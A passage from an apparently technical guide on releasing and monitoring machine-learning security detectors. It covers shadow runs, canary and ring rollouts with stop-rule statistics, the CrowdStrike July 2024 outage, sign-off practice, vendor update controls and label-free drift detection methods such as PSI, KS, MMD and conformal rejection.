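In a shadow run, the challenger scores the same live items as the incumbent, but its verdicts only go into a log. This tests the whole bundle at once, which a test on stored data cannot do.

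Analysts can compare the two bundles by checking only the items on which they disagree. Suppose each raises 1,000 alerts in a fortnight, and 700 of those are the same. The shared alerts add equally to both sides, so:

difference in false alarms = false alarms from the challenger alone − false alarms from the incumbent alone

Suppose the challenger bundle and the incumbent bundle each raise 300 alerts that the other does not. If 240 of the challenger's alerts and 280 of the incumbent's are false, the challenger raises 40 fewer false alarms and catches 40 more attacks. Analysts who can label 80 alerts a day need seven and a half days to label all 600. The comparison cannot show how many attacks both bundles missed.

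Two weeks is a sensible minimum for a shadow run on an office network, because weekday and weekend traffic differ. A period that includes the end of a month is better, since payroll and accounting programs may run only then.

A shadow run cannot test everything, because only the incumbent's decisions take effect. If the incumbent blocks an attachment, the program inside never starts, so the challenger cannot score the program's behavior. The team also does not learn how users react to the challenger's blocks.

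A bundle's code can still crash a machine when its decisions are switched off. The faulty file that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024 was part of an update for gathering data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). A shadow run on customers' machines therefore needs a staged rollout. Running the challenger on a separate server, with copies of the data, avoids the risk to customers' machines but doesn't test the challenger on their hardware.

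### Canaries, rings and waiting times

The main public guide to the later stages is *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The agencies recommend that a software maker's own staff use a new version first, which engineers call dogfooding. The maker then releases it to a small group of customers, the canary, and widens the release as its confidence grows. For an online service, the canary can be a few servers or a small share of the traffic. The guide covers configuration changes as well as code.

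The agencies give no group sizes or waiting times, because these depend on the product. For a routine model release by a vendor with a million machines, a plan might look like this:

| Stage | Machines | Minimum wait | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | 10,000, decisions off | 2 weeks | Wrong scores, slow scans, missing inputs |
| Own staff | 1,000 | 1 day | Crashes, blocked internal tools |
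| Canary | 10,000 | 2 days | Large rises in wrong quarantines |
| Second ring | 100,000 | 3 days | Smaller rises, less common software |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 2 weeks of close watching | Rare configurations, month-end programs |

Each rollout stage should last long enough to reveal the slowest fault the team wants to catch in it. A crash on loading appears within minutes if the machine is switched on. A slow memory leak takes days to show, and a start-up fault stays hidden until people restart their computers.

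Volunteers make a poor canary group if they all use new laptops in one country. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, told CRN that vendors need the right distribution of machines to avoid false assumptions about location and hardware. Random selection helps, and the 3/*n* rule from the previous section gives the number of machines needed. If one machine in 1,000 has an unusual disk driver, a random canary group of 3,000 machines has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 26% for a group of 300.

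Microsoft has an unusually large internal group to receive updates first. According to its *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment*, monthly updates to Defender for Endpoint, its security product for companies, go first to hundreds of thousands of employees and millions of internal devices. Microsoft monitors false positives, performance and reliability in each ring. Its office workforce probably runs little hospital laboratory software, so rings outside the company are still necessary.

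### What an automatic stop rule can detect

A stop rule halts the rollout when a count passes a limit. The CISA guide recommends writing acceptable error rates into the playbook beforehand and notes that automated monitoring reacts faster than human operators.

Suppose the incumbent wrongly quarantines one file a day per 10,000 machines. A canary of that size should then see about one wrong quarantine a day, and the team sets the rule to stop at five. If errors are independent, the daily count follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each count when the average is *m*:

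chance of at least *k* errors = 1 − *e*^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2! + … + *m*^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!)

With *m* = 1 and *k* = 5, the rule has a 0.4% chance of stopping a harmless release on any given day, or about one day in 270. If the new bundle makes ten times as many errors, *m* is 10 and the rule stops it on 97% of days. If it makes twice as many, *m* is 2 and the rule stops it on only about 5% of days, which gives about a 32% chance of catching the doubling within a week.

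Larger rings can detect smaller changes. In this table, the limits keep the risk of a needless stop below 0.5% a day:

| Machines | Expected errors a day | Stop at | Catches a tenfold rise | Catches a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 26% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 97% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 20 | Almost 100% | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 130 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Running a canary for longer has the same effect as adding machines. A canary of 10,000 machines should produce ten errors in ten days, so a limit of 20 on the ten-day total catches a doubling of the error rate 53% of the time. A team that cannot tolerate a doubling needs a canary that is large or runs for a long time.

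Real errors come in clusters, which makes the worst faults easier to catch but also means that one odd file on five machines can stop a good release. Teams can tell these cases apart by counting both distinct files and affected machines. The counts depend on someone recognising a wrong quarantine the same day, so teams often use a faster substitute, such as the number of files users restore.

Outside events can also raise error counts. If a browser maker publishes a new version on the day of the canary, both the new and incumbent bundles may flag it. The rule should therefore compare the canary with similar machines still running the incumbent.

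Crashed machines need a separate rule because they may send no error report. After its 2024 failure, CrowdStrike tracked recovery by comparing the number of connected sensors with the week before. That number normally varies by about 1%, so the comparison would miss a fault that disabled one machine in 500. The rollout system should also require positive evidence that updated machines are working before it moves to the next ring. Otherwise, a faulty release could advance because a broken monitoring system reported no errors.

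These rules reveal little about missed attacks. If one machine in 10,000 meets a real attack each day, a drop in recall from 95% to 80% means about one extra missed attack a week in the canary, and perhaps nobody will notice it. The shadow run and the recall tests on stored malware have to catch such a drop.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each protected computer. Part of the Windows sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. New sensor versions contain the program code and the learned models. Smaller files called Rapid Response Content arrive from the cloud and contain rules for spotting suspicious behaviour.

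CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to sensor version 7.11, released in February 2024. That version added detection of attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definitions file for this capability specified 21 input fields, but the sensor code supplied only 20.

The mismatch went undetected because no test needed the missing field. A rule can specify a pattern for each field or use a wildcard, which accepts anything. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in field 21. A stress test on 5 March also passed. The company released one set of rules that day and three more in April, all with a wildcard in field 21.

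On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two new sets of rules, one of which specified a real pattern for field 21. A program called the Content Validator had checked them using the definitions file, which called for 21 values, but the sensor supplied only 20. The company trusted this check, the March test and the earlier successful releases, so it sent them out at 04:09 UTC without a staged rollout. When a sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

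CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later. This protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. More than 8 million computers failed to restart properly, and Fortune 500 companies alone lost over $5 billion, according to Geller (2026) in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

The faulty file contained behavioural rules, not a learned model, and CrowdStrike states that this content is separate from the AI in its sensor. CrowdStrike released the learned models more slowly, in sensor versions that went first to its own staff and early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Staying behind did not protect them from the faulty file, which reached any Windows computer that was online at the time and running sensor version 7.11 or later.

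The company published six findings:

| Gap | Change |
|---|---|
| Nobody compared the number of fields defined with the number supplied when building the sensor | An automatic check at build time, in use from 27 July |
| The sensor did not check that a value existed before reading it | A check added on 25 July, and a sensor that supplies all 21 values |
| Tests used a wildcard in field 21 | Tests with a specific pattern in every field |
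| The validator assumed 21 inputs | New validator checks, due by 19 August |
| New sets of rules did not each go through testing in the component that reads them | Testing for every new set of rules |
| Rules went out without stages | A canary, successive rings, waiting time in each, and rollback |

A canary release would probably have helped most, because the fault appeared almost at once on ordinary machines. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a random 1% of machines and waited an hour, about 80,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8 million.

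The same mistake is easy to make with a learned detector. A feature that is zero in every test file is as untested as field 21 was, even if the model has passed tests on hundreds of thousands of files. Earlier successful releases are evidence only for the parts of the bundle they used. The oversized feature file behind Cloudflare's 2025 outage was also an ordinary data update.

### What vendors now have to do

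After the failure, Microsoft tightened the terms of its Microsoft Virus Initiative (MVI), a programme that helps antivirus makers fit their products into Windows. Version 3.0 requires members to release updates gradually through rings, monitor the effects and test their incident-handling procedures, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). A vendor that cannot meet the requirements loses its partnership and the access that comes with it, Weston says in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. The programme has roughly 100 members, according to an ESET executive whom Geller interviewed. A buyer outside this private partnership cannot enforce its conditions.

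The public descriptions cover stability better than detection quality. *Microsoft AMDR*, which the security vendor WatchGuard published to demonstrate compliance, describes four release channels, from internal testing to general distribution. A package that fails its tests cannot move to the next channel. The listed acceptance criteria cover crashes, performance, start-up time and compatibility with Windows, but set no limit on false alarms or missed attacks. For detection, Microsoft requires members to pass an independent laboratory test every year, which gives little information about a model that changes several times between tests.

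The CISA guide is voluntary. Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike contributed to it, so it probably reflects what large vendors consider workable. A small team can still use it as a checklist but must supply its own numbers.

### How fast to go

While an update stays in one rollout ring, machines in later rings lack the new protection. CISA and its partners warn that customers who stay on older versions to avoid faulty updates can expose themselves to other risks, because attackers study published security patches to find the holes they close. Delaying a detector update that stops an attack already under way likewise leaves machines exposed to that attack.

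A team can estimate how long a canary is worth running. Suppose an attack infects 20 machines a day that the update would have protected, at $5,000 each, so a day's delay costs $100,000. Suppose also that one update in 10,000 crashes all of the vendor's million machines, at $600 each, which is roughly in line with the CrowdStrike losses. Sending the update to everyone at once then has an expected loss of $60,000.

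longest worthwhile wait = (chance of a disaster × its cost) / cost of a day's delay

The longest canary worth running here is about 14 hours, if it catches nearly every disaster. At ten times the infection rate, that limit falls to less than an hour and a half. A one-hour canary is still worthwhile because a crash on loading appears within minutes, and the delay costs about $4,200 at the original infection rate. Delaying a routine retraining costs far less because the current model still catches most attacks, so the week-long schedule makes sense for it.

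Another option is to limit what a fast update can break. Microsoft releases updates to Defender's detection data several times a day, in stages. These updates change only components that run in user mode, where ordinary programs run and a crash seldom takes Windows down. The monthly updates can change code that runs in the kernel, and Microsoft tests them for weeks.

A fault in August 2026 shows that some risk remains. Users reported that Defender crashed a few seconds into a scan, and Windows Central's *Is Microsoft Defender crashing on your PC?* listed five versions of the detection data linked to the problem. Installing a newer version or going back to an older one reportedly fixed it. Microsoft had not commented when the article appeared, so the cause was uncertain. The reports describe failed scans and do not mention computers that could not start, but five successive versions linked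 to the crashes suggest that the staged release missed the fault several times.

Microsoft is also working with about a dozen vendors to move their products out of the kernel, but Geller found in March 2026 that the work was still at an early stage. Specialists told Geller that security software in user mode would react more slowly and be easier for malware to tamper with. Staged release is the protection vendors can apply now, before those problems are solved.

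Teams face growing pressure to make changes quickly. Joe Levy, who runs the security vendor Sophos, argued in a CRN interview (Alspach, 2026) that some of the outages in November 2026 came from organisations rushing to patch and reconfigure systems ahead of AI-driven attacks. Levy offered no figures and Sophos has a commercial interest in the subject, but the explanation is plausible. It gives teams a reason to shorten the waits in an emergency while keeping all the rollout stages.

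### Who signs off

Sign-off is the recorded decision to let a bundle move from one stage to the next. The person who built the model should not make that decision alone. In a workable division, the developer proposes the release, a validator checks the evidence, and the owner of the service makes the final decision. The owner, such as the head of security operations, is whoever is accountable for the harm if the tool blocks the wrong thing or misses an attack. The on-call engineer should also confirm that the team can return to the last known good bundle.

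Banks have the most developed sign-off practice. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Its central idea is effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the standing to get changes made. A junior analyst who can comment on a release but not delay it lacks that standing.

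The regulators add that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on reporting lines. A five-person team can therefore ask a colleague from another team to repeat the main test from the stored data. The validator should check the split by date, the threshold, the critical items and the rollout plan, and run at least one test the developer did not think of.

The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, confirms that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance applies to conventional machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover a language model that sorts alerts. It also excludes software that follows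 fixed rules with no statistical theory behind it, which probably describes the file that CrowdStrike released in July 2024. A bank that used staged rollouts only for its "models" would therefore not have staged that kind of update.

Later documents fill part of the gap. An OCC (2026) framework for examiners covers banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI, including agents. Its topics include testing, human control, outside vendors and independent challenge. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reported in September that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had also received questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI. Examiners may ask these questions, so a state-supervised bank should be ready to answer them.

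**Known weaknesses.** No bundle passes every test, so the owner has to accept some weaknesses in writing. A useful entry lists the weakness, the measured result, the temporary protection, the person who accepts it and an expiry date, because temporary exceptions without one easily become permanent. For example, a detector might catch 62% of malicious PDFs but 85% of malicious files overall. The owner could accept this until 1 March 2027, provided that the email filter opens every PDF attachment in a sandbox first.

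When a file changes several times a day, the owner approves the release procedure rather than each update. The procedure includes tests, rings and stop rules, and the system releases any update that passes. CISA and its partners recommend that senior business leaders formally approve the playbooks at least once a year. A change to the procedure itself, such as a shorter canary, should go through full sign-off.

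The bank regulators accept that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, they expect the bank to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to add controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. For a security tool, the emergency path could cut a two-day canary to one hour and let two named people approve by phone, but it should never skip the canary, the critical items or the stop rule. An urgent model can also start by raising alerts without blocking anything, which limits the harm from false alarms.

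The team should review each emergency release within a few working days. The validator completes the missing tests, and the owner decides whether the bundle stays. The team should also count how often it uses the emergency path. If a third of releases are emergencies, the normal path is too slow or people are avoiding it. The CISA guide advises treating near misses as real incidents, so an emergency release that the canary stopped deserves the same review as one that caused harm.

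### When the vendor updates the model

Many organisations buy their detectors and have no say in when the model changes. The bank regulators acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but they still expect a bank to understand how the product performs and to monitor it. Other buyers can do the same.

The buyer should first find out which parts of the product update themselves, because a setting that delays updates to the program may not delay updates to its rules or models, as CrowdStrike customers learned in 2024. CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy* documentation describes the separate controls they now have for four kinds of content. For each kind, customers can choose early access or general release, delay a general release by up to 72 hours, or stay on a particular version. They can pause all content except what CrowdStrike classes as critical to the system.

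Even a short delay can keep out a badly broken update, because vendors often withdraw one quickly. The July 2024 file was out for 78 minutes, so a two-hour delay would have kept it off a customer's machines, though a one-hour delay would not. Microsoft suggests putting less valuable machines in the early rings and the most valuable in later ones. A buyer with 2,000 computers might put 50 varied ones on early access, leave the office computers on general release and delay the servers by 24 hours. A person or an automatic check has to watch the 50 machines during those 24 hours.

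Delaying updates protects a buyer only from faults that show up elsewhere first, so it does not help with false alarms on the buyer's own software. Long delays can also cost money by putting warranty cover at risk. Mount Holyoke's *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates*, a page for staff at the American college, lists the previous sensor version as the default and says CrowdStrike recommends staying within two versions of the latest one for cover under its breach warranty.

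A local test set can find faults specific to one organisation. It should hold the organisation's own programs, installers and scripts, its suppliers' tools, and any files that the detector must never block. A script scans the set on an early-access machine whenever the version changes and reports any verdict that differs from the last run. The 3/*n* rule applies here too, and 3,000 varied files are a reasonable target. Most buyers should not keep live malware in the set. They can look at independent laboratory results for recall and use harmless test files to check that detection is switched on.

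Cloud services are harder to control because the buyer usually cannot delay updates to a model that runs on the vendor's servers. For a bot detector, the buyer can send a fixed set of requests from its own monitoring tools each day and record the scores. The buyer can also track the share of all visitors who score below its blocking threshold. If that share jumps from 4% to 9% overnight, either the traffic or the model has changed. The buyer can switch the rule from blocking to a milder response while it finds out which.

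The contract decides how much of this is possible, so the buyer should negotiate these points before signing. CISA and the FBI publish a *Secure by Demand Guide* for software buyers, and they observe that purchasing staff frequently do not check a supplier's security practices. For a learned detector, the useful terms are:

- notice of model and threshold changes, with a version number that the buyer can see
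- the right to delay an update, and to go back to the previous version for a stated period
- a description of the vendor's rings, waiting times and stop rules
- false-positive and recall figures for the buyer's main file types or traffic
- a deadline for telling customers about a faulty update

Vendors will probably resist giving advance notice of every small change, and such notice would be useless for updates that arrive several times a day. A reasonable compromise is advance notice for new models and changed thresholds, and a searchable log for everything else. A small customer may get none of these terms. The delayed ring and the local test set then matter more, because the customer can use both with the settings already in the product and no further agreement from the vendor.

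## Detecting drift without labels

Once a tool is live, a team has to notice problems weeks before it has trustworthy labels. It can do this by comparing recent data with older data and looking for changes in what the model receives and returns. Such a change is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the tool has become less accurate, because harmless traffic also changes all the time.

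### What a team can watch

Drift can appear in the inputs before it affects any verdict. For a file scanner, a team might track the typical file size, the share of files with a digital signature and the share that the parser cannot read.

An extractor may produce thousands of features, but most of them do not need monitoring. Chen and colleagues used a set of 20,000 features fixed in early 2015. Only about 2,100 of these still occurred in any app at the end of 2021, yet they were enough to keep a regularly retrained model accurate. They also had a higher average importance score than the features that had disappeared. It therefore makes sense to monitor a short list of the features on which the model relies most.

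Bot detection is harder to monitor this way. DataDome's *how to monitor ml models without labels* explains that most available features are categories with very many possible values, such as the browser's name or details of the encrypted connection. Their distribution can change very quickly because bots keep adapting. A team can track the 50 most common values and group the rest as "other".

The model's scores condense all the inputs into one number and react only to input changes that affect its output. Alert volume is even simpler, and every team already has it.

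A team can also run a second model, such as the previous release, on the same items and track how often the two verdicts differ. Models trained on different data tend to agree on familiar items and disagree on unfamiliar ones. As in a shadow run, analysts get a short list of disagreements to inspect, but the list won't include attacks that both models miss.

All of these measures are more useful when the team splits them by type of traffic. Cloudflare's *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* describes an earlier metric that covered a whole model, so engineers had to investigate segments such as Chrome browsers or iOS devices by hand. If a segment makes up 2% of the traffic, even a complete change in its scores moves any share calculated over all traffic by at most two percentage points.

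### Putting a number on the shift

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a distribution has moved. The team divides the scores into bands and compares the share of items in each band at some reference time, *p*, with the share now, *q*:

PSI = the sum, over all bands, of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q* / *p*)

Suppose a tool has three score bands:

| Score band | Reference share (*p*) | Share now (*q*) | Contribution to the index |
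|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

An index below 0.1 is usually treated as stable, so this change would raise no alarm even though the high band has grown by half. If the tool sends everything in that band to analysts, their workload has also grown by half.

The usual cut-offs for the population stability index come from banking. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace them to a 1994 work by Lewis on credit scoring. In Lewis's example, an index below 0.10 required no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 was a reason to investigate, and one above 0.25 was a possible reason to rebuild the model. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use these cut-offs without considering how often they cause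 false alarms or miss real shifts.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples from an unchanged population and divided them into ten equal bands. With 50 items per sample, the index still reached 0.25 about 24% of the time. With 500 items and a real shift of 0.1, it almost never did, as expected, because a larger sample gives an estimate closer to the true value. Whether a shift of 0.1 matters depends on the tool, which a fixed cut-off ignores.

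A team can also test whether chance explains the shift. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of items approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bands. For three bands, the product exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. The shift in the example reaches that threshold with about 96 items. For a tool that scores 10 million events a day, an index of 0.0000006 reaches it, so the result will be "significant" almost every day.

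At high volumes, the team therefore has to decide how large a change it will tolerate. Potgieter and colleagues suggest choosing a limit, such as five percentage points in any band, and testing whether the real shift exceeds it. A few thousand items would be enough to conclude that the ten-point shift in the example exceeds that limit. The team can base its limit on the number of extra alerts its analysts could handle.

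The population stability index becomes infinite when a band is empty in one period and occupied in the other, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out. Merging small bands avoids this. For a detector, one band should start at the threshold and another should cover the scores just below it, because ten equal bands would hide changes in the few items that score near or above the threshold.

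The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS) needs no bands. If *F*(*s*) is the share of items that score *s* or less, then:

KS = the largest value, over all scores *s*, of |*F*now(*s*) − *F*reference(*s*)|

In the example, the cumulative shares by band were 50%, 80% and 100%, and are now 40%, 70% and 100%, so the largest gap is 0.10. For unbanded scores and a fixed reference, chance produces a gap above about 1.36 / √*n* only 5% of the time, where *n* is the number of items. A gap of 0.10 exceeds this limit once there are more than about 185 items. Potgieter and colleagues warn that the limit does not apply directly to banded scores.

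### Comparing whole items

Both statistics examine one number at a time, so they can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half of all programs open network connections, the other half write to the system folder, and none do both. If next month half of all programs do both and the rest do neither, each share is still 50%, so a test on either feature alone finds no change.

A kernel two-sample test compares whole items using a kernel, a formula that rates the similarity of two items from 1 for identical items down towards 0 for very different ones. The test adds the average similarity within the old batch to the average within the new batch, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the batches. The result is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is close to zero if both batches come from the same distribution.

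To see how large the value could be by chance, a program mixes the two batches, splits the mixture at random many times and repeats the calculation for each split. If 1% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) used this test as a baseline.

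The work grows with the square of the batch size. Comparing 10,000 old items with 10,000 new ones involves about 200 million pairs, so teams usually test samples. They can also train a classifier to tell old items from new ones. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no difference. If it does better, the features it relies on show what has changed.

### Why a change in the attacks barely registers

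All these numbers describe the whole stream, and attacks are a tiny part of it. Take the earlier detector, which scores 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious. Suppose all 100 attacks score in the high band one day, then the attackers change their methods and all 100 score in the low band the next day, so the tool misses every attack.

The low band grows from 50% to 50.001% of events, and the high band shrinks from 20% to 19.999%. The population stability index is about 0.0000000007, more than a hundred million times below the customary cut-off. The KS statistic is 0.00001, while chance alone can produce a gap of 0.0004 in a day's data. Even a chi-square test would need about 8.6 billion events, more than two years of traffic, for the shift alone to reach the critical value of 5.99. A random sample of 10,000 events for a kernel test would probably contain no attacks.

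Alert volume is a better signal because attacks are a much larger share of alerts than of events. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, the tool raises about 199 alerts a day, which would fall to 100 if it missed every attack. But a fall in recall from 99% to 80% would remove only 19 alerts, and chance alone varies the daily count by about 14. Real counts vary far more, and at the American supercomputing centre the highest was more than five times the lowest. A drop can also mean there were fewer attacks.

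Drift statistics are therefore good at revealing changes in harmless traffic, which cause false alarms, and faults in the data. However, the absence of drift alerts is very weak evidence that the tool isn't missing attacks.

### Checking one item at a time

Some methods avoid this dilution by checking whether each new item resembles the model's training data. Transcend (2017) does this with conformal evaluation. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) explains why conformal evaluation works and introduces a faster successor, Transcendent.

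The method needs a measure of strangeness, which it can derive from almost any model. It also needs past items with known labels, called the calibration set. When the model gives a new item a verdict, the method compares that item with past items of the same class:

p-value = past items of that class at least as strange as the new one / all past items of that class

Suppose the model calls a file harmless, and only 30 of 10,000 harmless calibration files are at least as strange, giving a p-value of 0.003. If the team has set the limit for harmless verdicts at 0.01, the method rejects the verdict and sets the file aside for a closer look. The team chooses a limit for each class by searching on the calibration set, for example for the pair of limits that gives the best F1 score on the items that aren't rejected while rejecting fewer than 15%.

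Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent, which rejects some apps instead of classifying them, on 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps. They trained the Drebin detector on apps from 2014 and tested it on each month from 2015 to 2018. Without rejection, Drebin's F1 score averaged over time was between 0.44 and 0.48. On the apps Transcendent kept, the score was 0.76 for the version that needs the least computation and 0.95 for the version that takes a vote among ten models. Rejecting apps by the model's own probabilities instead gave only 0.39 to 0.53.

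The version that needed the least processor time, 11.5 hours, sets aside one part of the training data for calibration. The original Transcend trains a new model for every training item, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years.

Drebin would have missed every malicious app rejected by the version of the method that needs the least computation. The score used for this result ignores correct verdicts on harmless apps, so it does not show how many of them the method rejected needlessly. The test of the original Transcend joined two different collections to imitate drift. Barbero and colleagues measured a gap there between training and test malware more than three times as large as in their own data, which made drifting apps easier to spot.

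The harder problem is scale. The method rejected about 26 apps a day from a stream that averaged roughly 140. At the same rate, it would reject almost 2 million of 10 million daily events. A team that can inspect 80 items a day would have to limit rejections to one in 125,000, and it would need far more than 125,000 harmless calibration items to set that limit. The team would do better to use the method on items that already score fairly high, or to send rejected items to an automatic check, such as the CAPTCHA that Barbero and colleagues suggest for doubtful accounts.

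The result also depends on the measure of strangeness. For Drebin, apps counted as stranger the closer they were to the boundary between harmless and malicious apps, so an attack far on the harmless side would look typical.

CADE, which Yang, Guo and colleagues presented in 2021, measures distance from the training data instead. It trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each item into a short list of numbers, so that items of the same family end up close together. A new item far from every known family counts as drifting. Yang, Guo and colleagues describe their code as a tool for one kind of drift, previously unseen families, in programs that sort malware by family or network intrusions by type. It is not designed for gradual change within a known family.

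*Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024), which proposes a rival method, argues that CADE can overlook drift that harms a particular classifier, because its autoencoder is separate from the classifier and ignores the patterns the classifier depends on. The paper also objects that CADE needs training data at run time, which creates storage and security problems when the detector runs on customers' machines. These problems are smaller for the version of Transcendent that needs the least computation, because it can store a list of strangeness values instead of the items themselves.

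### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Two other methods try to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its verdict. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) starts with labelled validation data. If the model is right on 95% of those items, the team finds the confidence level that 95% of all the items exceed, say 0.80. If 91% of this week's items exceed 0.80, the estimated accuracy is 91%.

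Difference of confidences (DoC) estimates a model's loss of accuracy from the drop in its average confidence. If average confidence was 0.97 on the validation data and is 0.94 now, the simplest version estimates that accuracy has fallen by three percentage points. A more careful version first learns from several labelled datasets how drops in confidence relate to drops in accuracy.

Both methods assume that confidence stays related to correctness in roughly the same way after the data change, but an attacker can break that relation. In the evasion example from Ceschin and colleagues, the model was as confident when it was wrong as it had been when it was right, so both methods would count those misses as probably correct. Barbero and colleagues' poor results with the model's own probabilities also suggest that confidence can be an unreliable guide to correctness after the data change.

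Attacks are also so rare that accuracy barely falls even if the tool misses every one. A team could apply ATC to the alerts alone to estimate the share that are real. That may give an early sign of rising false alarms, but it leaves out the attacks that raised no alert.

### How well drift alarms track lost accuracy

A drift alarm is useful if it comes when a model is about to get worse. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, Mishra and Stamp (2025) tested this on 23,380 malicious Android apps from five families. They sorted each family by date, split it into batches of 50 and clustered similar apps within each pair of neighbouring batches.

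They then calculated the silhouette coefficient, which measures how well separated the clusters are. If *a* is an app's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its coefficient is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. If the average coefficient changed by more than 0.05 from one pair of batches to the next, they counted this as drift and retrained the classifiers, which had to tell one family from another.

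Berruz Chungata and colleagues (2026) extended the work with 23,190 apps from the same families. Their new detector is a one-class model, which learns a boundary around one batch without using labels. If the ratio of apps outside the boundary to apps inside it changes by more than a set amount in a later batch, the detector reports drift and learns a new boundary. They compared it with the clustering method and with MMD. This table gives the accuracy of the best classifier under constant retraining in each study:

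| Drift detector | Never retrained | Retrained on each alarm | Retrained on every batch | Training runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering (Mishra and Stamp) | 80.8% | 91.4% | 91.6% | 39% |
| One-class model (Berruz Chungata and colleagues) | 82.5% | 94.9% | 96.7% | Over 65% |
| Clustering (Berruz Chungata and colleagues) | 82.5% | 94.8% | 96.7% | Over 58% |
| MMD (Berruz Chungata and colleagues) | 82.5% | 93.8% | 96.7% | Over 69% |

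Retraining clearly helped, but the evidence that the alarms came at the right moments is weaker. In the 2025 study, the detector reported drift about 60% of the times it could have. Neither study compared its alarms with a simple schedule that retrains equally often, such as after every second batch, which might have done just as well.

The 2026 study also tuned its classifiers on the test apps, and it acknowledges this by treating the accuracies as an upper bound. It chose the detectors' settings by the resulting accuracy too, which a team without labels could not do. The one-class model led clustering by only 0.06 percentage points, far too little to matter, but it saved more training runs and took the least time to run.

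Both setups still need some labels. Each batch contained apps from one known malware family, and in practice somebody has to identify those apps first. The methods are better suited to a vendor that tracks known families than to a company watching raw traffic.

Kalný and colleagues studied Windows malware through the rules a model learns. They took the six largest families in EMBER2024, about 434,000 files, and trained a small decision tree in each two-month window. A decision tree amounts to a list of if-then rules, so they could compare which features the rules used from one window to the next. They then checked whether a change in the rules was associated with a change in accuracy in the following window.

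For trees that separated two malware families, the best measure had an average correlation of 0.42 with the change in accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlation ranged from 0.09 for one family to 0.81 for another. For trees that separated malware from harmless files, the job most detectors do, the strongest average was about 0.22, and the direction of the relation differed between families. Two-week windows did worse than two-month ones. The rejection rate of the version of Transcendent that needs the least computation had an average correlation of 0.23 in the family-against-family test but did much better on some pairs, so the researchers suggest combining both signals.

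A 16-month dataset contains only about eight two-month windows, so each correlation rests on a few points. Training a new tree in each window also requires labels. Kalný and colleagues describe a separate 2026 study in which Jurečková and Jureček created the drift themselves, so they knew when it happened. They used a program to alter malware from six families and detected the change with 92% accuracy. Natural drift may be more gradual and harder to detect than these deliberate changes.

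### Choosing the reference window

Every drift statistic needs a reference dataset, and the training data are usually a bad choice. They often contain far more malware than live traffic does, so live traffic would appear to have drifted on the first day. A better reference is live data from the first two to four weeks after release, if the team has checked that period for incidents. Until then, the team can use data from the shadow run.

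Comparing each week with the week before hides slow drift. If the high band in the three-band example gained one percentage point a week from the low band, each weekly index would be below 0.001. After ten weeks, the index against the original reference would be 0.063. The clustering and MMD detectors in the 2026 study have this weakness because they compare neighbouring batches. The one-class detector keeps the same reference until it reports drift.

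Comparing new data with a fixed reference eventually triggers an alarm every day about a change the team has already accepted. A practical arrangement is to keep two references, a fixed one to detect slow drift and data from the same weekday in recent weeks to detect sudden changes. The team should replace the fixed reference whenever it changes the release bundle, because scores from different models are not comparable.

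The reference also has to be large enough to represent normal traffic. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an Android detector that compares each new app with a store of earlier ones. Its drift check rejected more correct verdicts than it kept, and they suspect the store was too small.

### False alarms from many tests

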